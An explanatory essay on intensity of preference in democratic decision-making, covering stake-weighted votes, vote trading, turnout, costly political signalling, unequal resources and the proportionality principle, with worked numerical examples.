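A rough estimate of stakes is often enough. If a town overestimates some people's stakes by up to a factor of two and gets everyone else's right, the distortion can at most double. In the housing example, the renters win whenever the town gives each of them more than nine times a homeowner's weight, whether their true stakes are 50 times as large or 500.

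Voters may also do some of the correcting themselves. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) models people who consider the common good as well as their own interests when they rank the options. Suppose each homeowner weighs the average welfare of all residents against her own. Average welfare is 10 if the proposal passes and 0.9 if it fails, so she will vote for it once she gives average welfare about a tenth of the weight. To do this, she has to know how much the renters stand to lose. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang suggest public deliberation as a practical way to encourage such voting.

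Someone has to decide whose stakes are high, and a group that loses votes as a result is likely to object. The paper on stakes concedes that it may be impossible to justify extra representation for one group in a way the public will accept. It suggests giving every voter the same total voting power to divide among several issues, so that people reveal their stakes by where they spend it. Like relative utilitarianism, the scheme works best if everyone has the same total stakes, and its guarantee is weaker when some people have much more at stake overall than others.

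## Does vote trading let legislators reveal what they care about?

Legislators vote on many measures, so they can act on strong preferences without a special voting rule. In vote trading, also called logrolling, a legislator gives up her vote on a measure that matters little to her in return for a colleague's vote on one that matters more.

Take a legislature with three members, A, B and C, and two proposed projects.

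| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | +5 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Project Y | −2 | +5 | −2 | +1 |
| Both projects | +3 | +3 | −4 | +2 |

Each project would add 1 to total welfare, but each fails on its own by two votes to one. If A agrees to vote for Y and B agrees to vote for X, both projects pass. A and B gain 3 each, C loses 4, and total welfare rises by 2.

If each project is worth 3 to its sponsor instead of 5, A and B each gain 1 from the deal, so they still make it. C still loses 4, and total welfare falls by 2. A and B will trade whenever each project is worth more than 2 to its sponsor, but the deal raises total welfare only if each is worth more than 4. Between 2 and 4, the trade goes through but lowers total welfare, because neither A nor B has any reason to count C's loss.

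The trade shows that A cares more about getting X than about stopping Y, but choices alone can't show how much more or less she cares than C does.

### Buchanan and Tullock's defence

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for vote trading in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *Simple Majority Voting*, they argue that a passionate opponent of a measure and a barely interested supporter could both benefit if the opponent offered something in return for the supporter's vote. Voters in a referendum can't easily arrange such trades, because there are too many of them and a secret ballot hides whether anyone has kept a promise. Legislators can arrange them more easily because they are few and vote openly on one measure after another.

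Their example is a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. It might win a national referendum with 51% of the vote, even if few of its supporters felt strongly. In Congress, Southern Democrats would defeat it by promising enough of the lukewarm majority their support on other bills.

Buchanan and Tullock thought trading would change the result only when the minority cares more than the majority, since members of an equally intense majority can make counteroffers. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, give an example of such a counteroffer. Two bills are each about to pass by three votes to two. The strongest opponent of the first trades votes with the strongest opponent of the second, so both bills would now fail. But each bill has a supporter who feels just as strongly and cares less about the other bill. Those two supporters then trade votes too, and both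 bills pass.

On this basis, Buchanan and Tullock saw a "reasonably strong ethical case" for some vote trading. They also thought it would happen whether or not anyone approved.

### The farmers' roads

The same chapter contains a warning about trading, which Tullock first published in *Problems of Majority Voting* (1959). In his example, one hundred farmers live in a township where local roads connect their farms to the state highways. Each road serves four or five farmers. Any farmer can ask the township to repair his road, and if a majority agrees, all the farmers share the cost through a property tax. Without trading, every proposal fails, because about 95 farmers would be paying for a road they don't use.

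The farmers could avoid this if each decided what standard of repair he wanted for roads in general and voted for every proposal that met it. The township would then maintain all its roads to the standard the median farmer preferred. Buchanan and Tullock call this the "Kantian" solution and treat it as roughly correct. But a farmer can do better by voting to repair his own road and against repairing the others. As more farmers do this, those who still vote on principle end up paying for other people's roads while their own deteriorate, so they start bargaining too.

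Suppose there are 20 roads with five farmers on each, and each repair costs every farmer 1, or 100 in total. A repair is worth 15 to each of the five farmers who use the road, or 75 in total, which is less than it costs, so no road is worth repairing. But the farmers on 11 roads form a majority of 55. If they vote to repair one another's roads, each of them pays 11 and receives a benefit of 15, while the other 45 farmers each pay 11 and get nothing.

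This majority is unlikely to last, because the excluded farmers can offer some of its members a better deal. Buchanan and Tullock expected overlapping bargains instead, in which the users of each road find just enough partners to get it repaired. The township then repairs all 20 roads, and every farmer pays 20 for a benefit of 15. Each farmer's bargain looked good to him because he counted the cost of the 11 repairs he had agreed to support but not the nine that others arranged without him. Refusing to bargain would leave him worse off, since he would still pay for the other roads but lose his own repair.

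Buchanan and Tullock thought the same thing would happen with special tax exemptions and with any public spending whose benefits are more concentrated than its costs. But they allowed that if some farmers care intensely about the condition of all the roads, the extra repairs may be better than the Kantian solution, which ignores how strongly anyone feels. They looked for a remedy in the voting threshold rather than in a ban on trading.

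### Everyone trades and everyone loses

Riker and Brams (1973) showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* that a series of trades can leave every legislator worse off even though each trade benefits both legislators who make it. Casella and Macé (2020) set out Riker and Brams's example, which has three members and six bills, in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*

| Bill | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
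|---|---|---|---|
| X | +3 | +2 | −4 |
| Y | +3 | −4 | +2 |
| W | +2 | −4 | +3 |
| Z | −4 | +2 | +3 |
| T | −4 | +3 | +2 |
| V | +2 | +3 | −4 |
| All six | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Two members favour each bill, so without trading all six pass and everyone gains 2. But Member 2 would give up X to stop Y, and Member 3 would give up Y to stop X. Member 2 therefore trades her vote on X for Member 3's vote on Y, and both bills fail. The other pairs then make similar trades.

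| Trade | Bills that still pass | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | All six | +2 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| 2 and 3, on X and Y | W, Z, T, V | −4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| 1 and 2, on W and Z | T, V | −2 | +6 | −2 | +2 |
| 1 and 3, on T and V | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade makes both partners 2 better off and the member left out 6 worse off. Everyone trades twice and is left out once, so everyone ends up 2 worse off.

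Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society and that systematic trading is the danger. Their example gives little support to the claim about occasional trading, since the first trade reduces total welfare from 6 to 4. Even a single trade can do net harm if outsiders lose more than the traders gain.

They hoped the paradox would help explain the tariff policy that the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider described in a 1935 book. In his account, Congress meant to protect a few deserving American industries but ended up protecting industries so indiscriminately that the policy no longer made sense. A 1975 follow-up, also titled *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox can occur even under a unanimity rule, so a higher voting threshold won't necessarily prevent it.

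### Where trading stops

The three members could agree to undo all their trades, which would restore everyone's gain of 2. But then Members 2 and 3 would again want to trade X for Y, and the process could start over.

Trading can also go differently. Casella and Macé note that after the first trade, Members 2 and 3 could make a second one, on W and V, so that only Z and T would pass. Members 2 and 3 would gain 5 each and Member 1 would lose 8. Trading would then stop, because neither a pair of members nor all three together could find another trade that benefited everyone involved. The result is Pareto optimal, which means that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, but total welfare is 2 instead of the 6 that majority rule would have produced without trading.

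Casella and Palfrey proved that some sequence of trades always leads to a stopping point of this kind, for any number of voters and proposals, as long as a voter's preference on one proposal doesn't depend on what happens to the others. Simple trades must eventually end because each partner swaps a vote on a proposal that matters less to them for a vote on one that matters more, and the number of votes is limited. More complicated trades can cycle, but trading will still eventually stop if every beneficial trade has some chance of happening next.

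If groups of any size can trade, the final result is always Pareto optimal. But it may not be the result that a majority would prefer to every alternative, even when one exists. The theory assumes that legislators look only at the immediate effect of each trade, but Casella and Macé report that foresight doesn't solve the problem, because voters who think several trades ahead may be unable to reach a point where trading stops.

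In *Trading Votes for Votes: An Experimental Study*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) tested whether people trade votes as the theory predicts. They put subjects in committees of five, told them what each of two or three proposals was worth to them, and let pairs exchange votes by computer. In every version of the experiment, at least two thirds of the committees' final vote allocations were stable. On average, subjects gained or gave up votes on a proposal as the theory predicted.

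The individual trades matched the theory less well. Many changed no result, because subjects kept collecting votes on their most valuable proposals even when an extra vote made no difference. They may have been guarding against later trades by others. As a result, the votes they collected were a good guide to what they cared about.

### How often does a trade help the group?

In *Equilibria and group welfare in vote trading systems* (2025), Matthew Jones calculated how often a trade can be expected to raise total welfare. In his main example, 11 voters decide two issues. Each voter's preference on each issue is a random number between −1 and 1, and two voters may trade without knowing each other's preferences. If all values are equally likely, one trade in nine is good for the group, and the average trade is harmful.

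A vote gained by trading matters only when it turns a six-to-five result into five to six. The trade then defeats the larger side, which usually has more to lose when both sides care equally on average. The trader has to gain a great deal to make up for that loss. In Jones's example, she must care at least two thirds of the maximum intensity more about the issue on which she gains a vote than about the one on which she gives up hers.

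Jones also considered a case very close to Dahl's, in which about half the voters strongly oppose each proposal and the rest mildly support it. Trading does much better here, with around 95% of trades helping the group, because strong opponents usually trade for the votes of people who barely care. This supports Buchanan and Tullock's argument on issues where one side clearly feels more strongly. The benefit shrinks when all voters can trade at once, because each trade is then less likely to decide an outcome.

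To see which case is closer to reality, Jones used American survey answers on ten issues, including background checks for gun buyers, vaccine requirements in schools and free trade. He simulated committees for all 45 pairs of issues. About a third of the trades helped the group, and the average effect was again negative.

These figures depend on treating answers on a seven-point scale as comparable measures of intensity, which they may not be. The simulated voters also traded with strangers, whereas legislators often know what their colleagues want. That knowledge would help legislators avoid pointless trades, but also find the trades that overturn a majority.

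### Evidence from Congress

Researchers can rarely observe vote trades in a real legislature, so they infer them from how members vote. Casella and Palfrey's experimental paper describes how the economist Thomas Stratmann did this for the US Congress in studies from 1992 and 1995. He identified votes that went against the interests of a member's own constituents, estimated statistically how far trading could explain them, and attributed a substantial fraction of them to trading. The 1992 study concerned farm bills, which suit this method because it is fairly easy to tell which districts grow a crop. A member from a city who votes for subsidies to sugar growers, for example, may be returning a favour.

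She may also be following her party, pleasing a donor or voting for what she thinks is good policy. The estimate depends on how well the researcher can separate these motives and work out what her constituents want. In a 2016 study, Guerrero and Matter looked for networks of members who repeatedly supported each other in recorded votes and as cosponsors of bills. Their method doesn't require judging each district's interests, but it also picks up friends and allies who simply agree with each other.

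Even perfect evidence that legislators trade votes would not show whether trading raises total welfare, because a researcher would also need to know how much the trades harm people outside them.

### Secrecy, agendas and having something to sell

Riker and Brams found that "logrolling" had no bad connotations when it meant neighbours helping each other clear land or build houses. It became a term of disapproval when people applied it to votes. The political scientist Arthur Bentley thought the disapproval was naive. He argued in 1908 that trading was compromise in its practical form, and that groups who couldn't settle their differences in a legislature might turn to violence.

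Vote trading is often secret, though compromise doesn't have to be. Casella and Palfrey point out that legislators who vote against their constituents' interests have no reason to advertise it. In Congress, committees can also write a deal into the text of a bill, so that no suspicious vote takes place. Constituents then can't judge whether their representative gave up something they cared about, or what she got for it.

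Whoever controls the agenda can exploit legislators' willingness to accept a package. In the version of the three-legislator example where each project gives its sponsor 3 and costs each of the others 2, now assume that C has a project too. Each project would fail alone, and a single bill containing all three would also fail because it would cost everyone 1. Casella and Macé describe a trick, discovered by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia, that gets all three through. The chair splits every project in half and writes three bills.

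| Bill | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of A's project and half of B's | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Half of A's project and half of C's | +0.5 | −2 | +0.5 |
| Half of B's project and half of C's | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| All three bills | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every bill passes by two votes to one, yet every legislator ends up worse off. The legislators vote for what they want each time, but the chair chooses the packages. The order of votes matters too. In experiments by Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy, subjects sometimes voted against their own interests in the hope that others would return the favour. They approved early proposals more often than later ones, and those who controlled the agenda put their own favourites first.

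Finally, trading helps only legislators who have a vote that others need and are willing to give it up. A trade that benefits both partners has to change at least two results, so each partner must have a vote that can decide one. A legislator who is always on the losing side by a wide margin has nothing to offer, however much her constituents stand to lose. A legislator whose constituents have a great deal at stake in every bill may have a vote that others want, but as Buchanan and Tullock explain in *The Structure of the Models*, someone who cares equally about every issue never has a reason to trade one vote for another.

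People without a vote are even worse off. The bargaining power that would have saved Southern Democrats' radio time could also help them protect segregation, and no southern senator was trading votes on behalf of the many Black residents whom southern states kept from voting.

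## Do people who care more already have more influence?

Ordinary citizens can't easily trade votes as legislators do, but they can choose whether to vote, campaign, protest or give money. John Hart Ely (1978), in *Constitutional Interpretivism*, thought majority rule already reflects intensity through these choices. He dismissed the idea that democracy ignores intensity as a "bromide", reasoning that people with less to gain or lose from a decision are less likely to vote on it or try to persuade others. Manski, who quotes the passage, calls this a conjecture.

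### Who turns out to vote

In the standard model of turnout, a person votes when pB is greater than C, where p is the chance that her vote changes the result, B is how much she would gain if her side won, and C is the welfare she loses to the time and effort of voting. Suppose p is one in a thousand and C is 0.002 units of welfare. A resident with 1 unit at stake stays home, because pB is only 0.001, while a resident with 3 units at stake votes, because pB is 0.003. C differs from person to person, so some people with mild preferences vote and some with intense preferences don't, but on average voters care more than abstainers.

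In a large town, 60% of residents would gain 1 from a measure and 40% would lose 3. If the cost of voting is equally likely to take any value from zero up to some maximum, each group's turnout is proportional to how much its members care, so when 10% of supporters vote, 30% of opponents do. For every 100 residents, that makes 6 votes for the measure and 12 against, and the measure fails.

These figures slightly overstate the opponents' lead. A vote for the side that is behind is more likely to change the result, which gives supporters an extra reason to turn out. But this can't put the supporters ahead. If they were ahead, an opponent's vote would be more likely to matter, and the opponents win even when all votes are equally likely to matter.

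In a draft of *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, Krishna and Morgan (2012) extend this reasoning to large elections. As the electorate grows, the chance that majority rule picks the option with the greater total welfare approaches certainty. In a large enough electorate, a side with only 10% of voters would therefore almost certainly win if they cared, on average, more than nine times as much as the other 90%. The result assumes that people vote only to affect the outcome, that voting is almost no burden for some of them, and that the burden is unrelated to which side people are on or how much they care. The published version, Krishna and Morgan (2015), allows for more uncertainty about the size of the electorate and needs further conditions, without which the option with less total welfare can win.

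Only simple majority rule has this property. If a measure needs two thirds of the vote to pass, its supporters must cast twice as many votes as its opponents, and each opponent's vote is also about twice as likely to be decisive as a supporter's. In the draft's model, the two-thirds rule therefore gives the opponents' welfare four times the weight of the supporters'.

Compulsory voting removes the filter, so if the threat of a fine brings everyone in the town to the polls, the measure passes by 60 to 40 again. *Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic?* adds that people with no interest in politics may vote more or less at random, which makes the less popular candidate more likely to win. *The Benefits of Costly Voting* (Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles, 2010) reports that in Australia, where voting is compulsory, being listed first on the ballot gives a candidate an edge of about 1%.

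Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles also show that a cost of voting can raise total welfare even if the money or effort is wasted. Suppose two committee members want opposite things, each is equally likely to have an intensity of 1 or 5, and a coin toss settles ties. If attending the meeting is free, both attend and the coin decides. Now suppose attending costs 0.6. Attending raises a member's chance of winning by one half, whatever the other member does. This is worth 0.5 to a mild member and 2.5 to an intense one, so only intense members attend. Half the time, one member is intense and the other is mild. The intense member then wins, which is worth 2.5 more to her than a coin toss, while the mild member loses 0.5. This gain of 2 in half of all meetings averages 1 per meeting, before subtracting the cost of attending. One member attends on average, at a cost of 0.6, so the net gain is 0.4. If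 intense members cared only twice as much as mild ones, the cost would exceed the benefit.

In this model, a government would never want compulsory voting and might even want to charge people to vote. Southern US states once charged poll taxes, which kept many poor people from voting however much they cared. This effect is missing from the model because it assumes that the burden of voting reduces everyone's welfare by the same amount.

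Another problem with the theory is that p, the chance that one vote decides the result, is tiny in real elections. *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* (Kaplow and Kominers 2020) collects several estimates. The chance was about 1 in 60 million in the 2008 US presidential election, 1 in 89,000 in US House elections, and 1 in 15,000 in state legislative elections. If voting costs someone the equivalent of $10, she would have to value winning a House race at $890,000 before it made sense to vote in the hope of deciding the result.

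Turnout also doesn't rise and fall with p, the chance that one vote decides the election. In 2008, a vote in a handful of close states was about a hundred times more likely to be decisive than a vote in the safest states, but turnout differed far less. In field experiments that Alan Gerber and colleagues reported in 2017, people's beliefs about how close a race was had essentially no effect on whether they voted.

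Most voters must therefore have other reasons for voting, such as a sense of duty or the satisfaction of taking part. Once large numbers of people vote for such reasons, hardly anyone still decides whether to vote based on the chance of swaying the result, and Krishna and Morgan's filter almost vanishes. Turnout then depends on who likes voting and who finds it easy. If these traits are unrelated to people's preferences, those who vote are a representative sample of the population, and the mild majority wins however low turnout is. If they are related, Kaplow and Kominers prove that voters' opinions can differ from the population's in any direction and to any degree.

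The filter could return if people who care more about an issue also get more satisfaction from voting on it. That seems likely, but the effect may be too small to change the result. Suppose 50% of the town's supporters and 70% of its opponents vote. The opponents care three times as much, but the measure still passes by 30 votes to 28 for every 100 residents. The opponents win only if their turnout rate is more than 1.5 times the supporters' rate.

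### Showing candidates how much you care

People can also influence a decision before anyone votes, by writing letters, attending rallies or giving money. In *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, Hill (2022) models how candidates could learn from such actions who cares most.

His model has two candidates and three voters, for example Maya and Tom, who want a bus lane, and Ruth, who wants parking. Each voter has an intensity of either 1 or some higher number, say 6. The candidates know which option each voter prefers and how common strong feelings are, but only the voter knows her own intensity. Each voter first decides whether to do something that takes time, effort or money. The candidates see who has acted and promise either the bus lane or parking, and then the voters vote.

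The candidates care only about winning votes, but they may still side with Ruth against the majority. Voters respond to policy, but they may also be put off by a candidate's manner or record. Hill represents these other influences with a random number for each voter. The more a voter cares about the policy, the less likely the other influences are to outweigh it. Suppose the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and +10. A candidate who backs a voter's preferred option when his rival doesn't is then 5 percentage points more likely to get her vote if her intensity is 1, and 30 points more likely if it is 6. If he knows that Ruth's intensity is 6 and that Maya's and Tom's are 1, he can expect a promise of parking to gain him 0.3 of a vote on average from Ruth and lose him 0.05 each from Maya and Tom. His rival can make the same calculation, so both promise parking.

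More generally, candidates side with Ruth when they think her intensity is greater than Maya's and Tom's combined. She would like them to think she is intense even when she isn't, so they have no reason to believe her if she just says so. They can believe her if she does something that wouldn't be worth doing if her intensity were only 1.

Hill describes three equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that nobody could improve on by changing only their own actions.

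| Who acts when intense | How common intensity must be | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth only | Less than about 30% of voters | Parking wins whenever Ruth acts |
| All three | A wide range, from 1 in 7 to 6 in 7 when high intensity is 6 | Parking wins if Ruth acts and neither of the others does |
| Ruth and one of the others | More than half of voters | Parking wins if Ruth acts and that other voter doesn't |

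Hill's proofs also require the high intensity to be large enough. When only Ruth acts, her action has to cost at least 1, because even if she cared only mildly, she would accept any lower cost to be sure of parking. Acting costs less in the other two equilibria, where the majority may act too and Ruth can't be sure of winning. In the last equilibrium, a member of the majority stays silent even when she cares intensely. The candidates know this, so they don't treat her silence as indifference, a mistake Walker accused theorists of making about apathy.

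To work out whether acting raises total welfare, suppose that a quarter of voters are intense and that all three voters act if they are intense. The chance that Maya and Tom are both mild is 9/16, so acting would be worth 9/16 to a mild Ruth and must cost at least that much to deter her. If it costs exactly that, an intense Ruth will still act, because a 9/16 chance of parking is worth about 3.4 to her. An intense Maya will too, because otherwise she would lose the bus lane three times in 16.

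Parking wins only when Ruth is intense and the other two are mild, which happens in 9 elections out of 64. In those elections, total welfare is 6 instead of the 2 under the bus lane, so the average benefit across all elections is 36/64. But each of the three voters acts a quarter of the time, and acting lowers that voter's welfare by 9/16, so the average total loss is 27/64. Showing who cares more therefore uses up three quarters of the benefit, leaving a net gain of 9/64, or 0.14 per election.

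If the high intensity were 5, the costs of signalling would equal its benefit, and below 5 they would exceed it. Hill gives 5 as the threshold for this equilibrium. Maya and Tom are worse off on average whatever the high intensity is, because they sometimes lose the bus lane and sometimes pay to keep it.

In a review of Hill's book on the same theory, Goidel and colleagues found the model well constructed but doubted that it describes real politics. They cited research showing that candidates often misjudge what voters want, perhaps because most of the people who contact politicians already agree with them. Candidates might then know more about how strongly people feel than about what the majority thinks, the reverse of what Hill assumes. They also asked what happens when voters' efforts to show how strongly they feel turn violent or backfire.

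Hill answered in his *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie’s Review* (2023). He said that candidates would sometimes side with an intense minority even if they knew everyone's position and intensity, so hidden intensity isn't what makes majorities lose. This answers only part of the objection, because candidates who are wrong about what the majority wants may override the majority by accident. He conceded that his calculation leaves out harm to other people, which the minority's gains would also have to outweigh. In the example with Ruth, harm to bystanders averaging more than 0.14 per election would outweigh the benefit. He also said he does not think it is necessarily good for majorities to lose.

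### Guns and the Senate

In December 2012, a gunman murdered twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls found that 90% of Americans favoured more background checks on gun buyers, but an amendment to strengthen the checks failed in the Senate the following April. President Obama said it failed because opponents "make sure to stay focused on this one issue during election time", while most supporters don't.

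Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019), in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, tested whether voters with this kind of focus affect how senators vote on guns. Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up for election every two years, so the researchers could compare how senators close to an election voted on a bill with how colleagues whose elections were years away voted on it. They also compared each senator's votes early and late in their career, in case party leaders had timed gun votes to suit particular senators.

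They expected a senator to change sides near an election only if a strong single-issue group opposed the senator's usual position. On guns, they expected only Democrats to switch. They made similar predictions about the environment, where committed voters mostly want more regulation, and abortion, where both sides have committed voters.

| Issue | Who shifted in the last two years of a term | Size of the shift |
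|---|---|---|
| Guns | Democrats, towards gun rights | 7 to 8.5 points between senators, about 10 within a senator's career |
| Environment | Republicans, towards regulation | 1.7 to 2.2 points between senators, 1.3 to 1.4 within a career |
| Abortion | Neither party | No significant shift |

Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, voted on gun legislation 11 times in the study period. He took the pro-gun side only once, in 2008, and that was the only one of the 11 votes held in the last two years of his term.

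Democrats who were retiring or had won their last election by a very large margin didn't shift on guns, which suggests that the others shifted because they feared losing their seats. Democrats also shifted only in states with a moderate number of gun enthusiasts, as estimated from subscriptions to gun magazines. A senator can ignore gun enthusiasts if there are few of them, and if there are very many she has reason to vote their way throughout her term.

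Campaign money probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Spending on lobbying over gun policy was about 2% of what finance and insurance or health interests spent. VoxEU's *Guns and Votes* suggests that supporters of gun rights may also be more willing to vote and to organise ballot initiatives, so a direct vote on the question might not help the majority.

This is good evidence that senators respond to voters who decide on a single issue, but it explains only part of what happened in 2013. The amendment failed with 54 of 100 votes because it needed 60. A shift of 7 to 10 percentage points also means most Democratic votes on guns didn't depend on how close the next election was.

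We also can't tell whether the minority's success raised total welfare, because the study doesn't test whether the 10% cared more than nine times as much, on average, as the other 90%. Senators respond to how much voters care about guns relative to everything else that affects their vote, and Hill defines intensity in the same relative way. This is closer to salience than to strength of feeling, so someone who votes only on guns may care less about them than someone who votes on health care.

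### When the same action costs people different amounts

We can judge how much people care from their actions only if we know how difficult those actions were for them. Attending a public meeting is much harder for a night-shift nurse than for a retired man.

In *Voice and Equality* (1995), the political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady argued that people stay out of politics because they can't take part, don't want to, or haven't been asked. Only the second reason involves weak preferences. They found that taking part requires time, money and skills such as running a meeting or writing a letter, which people often learn at work. Free time is spread more evenly between rich and poor than money is, so hours volunteered are probably a less biased guide to intensity than donations.

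Suppose a council is deciding whether to keep a bus route or spend the money on resurfacing a road. Fifty well-off drivers want the road and fifty poor residents need the bus. Each person is willing to make a sacrifice worth a fifth of what the result is worth to them.

| | Each driver | Each bus user |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 1 | 4 |
| Sacrifice they are willing to make | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Welfare lost by giving $100 | 0.1 | 1 |
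| Donation | $200 | $80 |
| Total from all 50 | $10,000 | $4,000 |

The drivers outspend the bus users by two and a half to one, although each bus user cares four times as much and makes four times the sacrifice. If the money decides the result, the drivers gain 50 in total and the bus users lose 200. Willingness to pay has the same bias.

Influence is also unequal because some groups are easier to organise than others. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups can act more easily because each member receives a larger share of the benefit. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $1,000 and always succeeds. Five landlords would each gain $3,000 from a change in the rent rules, so any one of them would pay for a campaign alone. Five hundred tenants would each lose $900. Together they have $450,000 at stake and the landlords have only $15,000, but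 no tenant will spend $1,000 to save $900, and each would rather let the others pay. The tenants face this problem even if $900 matters far more to each of them than $3,000 does to a landlord.

Hill recognises that people in a large electorate have the same reason to leave the work to others. He solves this by assuming that candidates consider a group intense only if every member acts, so one absence would spoil the signal. Real politicians don't apply such a strict test, and a tenant can usually miss a rally without anyone noticing.

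Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson thought they could do so by offering benefits only to members, such as insurance or a magazine. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, Schattschneider (1957) had already rejected the idea that organisations become less powerful and less intense as they grow. His counterexample was the nation state, which is enormous and inspires fierce loyalty.

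Schattschneider was more concerned with which conflicts reach the public. He called organisation "the mobilization of bias", meaning that every form of political organisation helps people pursue some conflicts and suppresses others. One way to stop a conflict from growing is to give nobody the power to deal with it. If no public body controls the bus route, its users have no meeting to attend and no official to write to, however much they care. He also pointed out that people react less to policies they can't easily see. A tax included in the price of goods causes less anger than a bill for the same amount, so the design of a policy can affect how intense opposition is.

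Hill replies to the objection about unequal resources that the sacrifice matters in his model, not the action itself. Giving $1,000 is almost no sacrifice for a billionaire, so a candidate should learn almost nothing from it about how much he cares. A rich person has to do much more than a poor one to send the same signal. LaGina Gause develops this argument in *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022), arguing that a protest by people with few resources gives legislators better evidence of strong feeling than a similar protest by people with plenty, and that legislators who want to keep their seats therefore have more reason to respond.

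This works in the bus example if the candidates know how much a dollar matters to each side. They can divide the drivers' $10,000 by ten to allow for their wealth, compare that $1,000 with the bus users' $4,000, and conclude correctly that the bus users care four times as much. But candidates also need money for their campaigns, and the drivers' $10,000 buys more advertising than the bus users' $4,000, even though the bus users care more. Hill's model leaves this out by assuming that candidates gain only information from donations.

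The correction also works only if poor people can act in proportion to how much they care. Suppose each bus user has only $10 left after rent and food, so together they give $500. After the same adjustment for wealth, they seem to care half as much as the drivers, when they actually care four times as much. A candidate would learn more from finding out how many of them need the bus to get to work.

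## Does political equality mean equal votes or equal weight for interests?

A council that knew which residents needed the bus could give them extra votes on whether to keep it. Many people would say this violates political equality, even if it increases total welfare. But the bus users could also appeal to political equality. If they would lose their jobs without the bus, while a worn road merely annoys drivers, counting everyone's vote equally seems to give the bus users' interests too little weight.

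These complaints rest on different meanings of political equality. It can mean equal votes, so that each person has the same voting power over each decision. It can also mean equal consideration of interests, so that equal interests get equal weight and larger stakes may get more.

### Two arguments from equality

The argument for equal votes goes like this:

1. Citizens are equals, and none has a higher standing than the rest.
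2. Anyone with more power than others over decisions that bind them all ranks above them.
3. A vote is power over such decisions.
4. So every citizen should have the same number of votes.

The argument for giving more influence to people with more at stake also starts from equality:

1. Equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
2. A shared decision often affects some people's interests much more than others'.
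3. A group gives weight to people's interests by giving those people influence over the decision.
4. So a person's influence over a decision should grow with her stakes in it.

With equal votes, the town passes its measure 60 to 40. With one vote per unit at stake, each supporter has one vote and each opponent has three, so the minority wins 120 to 60.

Citizens can be equals and equal interests can deserve equal weight, so the two principles are compatible. The disagreement is about what they imply for voting. Supporters of weighted votes deny that having more votes on one decision ranks anyone above others. Supporters of equal votes can reply that influence isn't the only way to give interests due weight, because voters can also consider the interests of people they could outvote.

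Scholars use "political equality" in both senses. In *Political equality*, Beramendi, Besley and Levi (2024) treat it as equal consideration and study it by examining who takes part in politics and who gets represented. Saunders defines it as equal influence, or an equal chance of influence, but thinks a system can be democratic without such equality as long as everyone has some influence. He notes that if people's say should match their stakes, justice may require giving women more influence than men over a decision that affects women more.

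### The proportionality principle

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose replacing equal power with the rule that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes."

They use "power" mainly to mean formal power, such as votes, vetoes and the right to take certain decisions directly. In principle they also include influence from charisma, manipulation, threats, bribes or belonging to a large organisation. They leave out influence from giving good reasons. If an engineer persuades her neighbours that a bridge is unsafe, they vote on a judgement that is now their own, so she hasn't taken any of their power. For the same reason, experts don't get extra votes.

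Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes in terms of human flourishing, not money, and rely on a theory of social justice to compare people's interests. They add that it "does not suffice to feel strongly about an issue". The woman who hasn't heard that the town's measure will close her clinic would therefore get extra votes, but her furious neighbour who never uses the clinic would not.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think their principle, that power should be proportional to stakes, explains practices that equal power can't. If democracy meant equal power, the whole world would have to vote in every important election. In practice, towns decide local matters and nations decide national ones, because outsiders usually have less at stake. People decide for themselves where to live and what to believe, because only they have a stake in those choices. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares.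 A national election gives each citizen one vote because citizens have roughly equal stakes in the general business of government.

Most of these practices either give people a vote or give them none, which is much cruder than proportionality. If the town builds an incinerator at its edge, a resident on the far side of town has a vote, but a family just over the boundary has none, even though they breathe the smoke. Shareholders can have different numbers of votes, but employees usually have none, even though they may lose their jobs. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this last point and count the capitalist firm among the institutions that need more democracy.

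They support the principle with arguments from respect and autonomy, and with a theorem about outcomes. If each voter's weight equals the difference in her welfare between two options, and everyone votes for their own interests, the weighted majority picks the option with greater total welfare.

The theorem also allows extra weight for people who are badly off, through a scale on which each further unit of welfare counts for less. On a square-root scale, for example, a supporter whose welfare rises from 100 to 121 gets one vote, because the square root rises from 10 to 11. An opponent whose welfare falls from 25 to 16 also gets one vote, although the loss of 9 is less than half the supporter's gain of 21.

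With more than two options, each pair needs its own weights. Suppose three residents are choosing a site for a clinic, and their welfare under each option is as follows.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ruth | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 3 | 4 |

With one vote each, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. With weighted votes, A beats B by 10 to 2, A beats C by 10 to 3, and C beats B by 3 to 2. This cycle disappears because the weighted results follow the totals. Tom and Ruth have little at stake between A and C, so they can no longer outvote Maya.

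Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a council that knows everyone's stakes still has reason to hold a vote, because it may know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. For example, a new road will greatly affect the families beside it, but some may want the customers it brings while others dread the noise.

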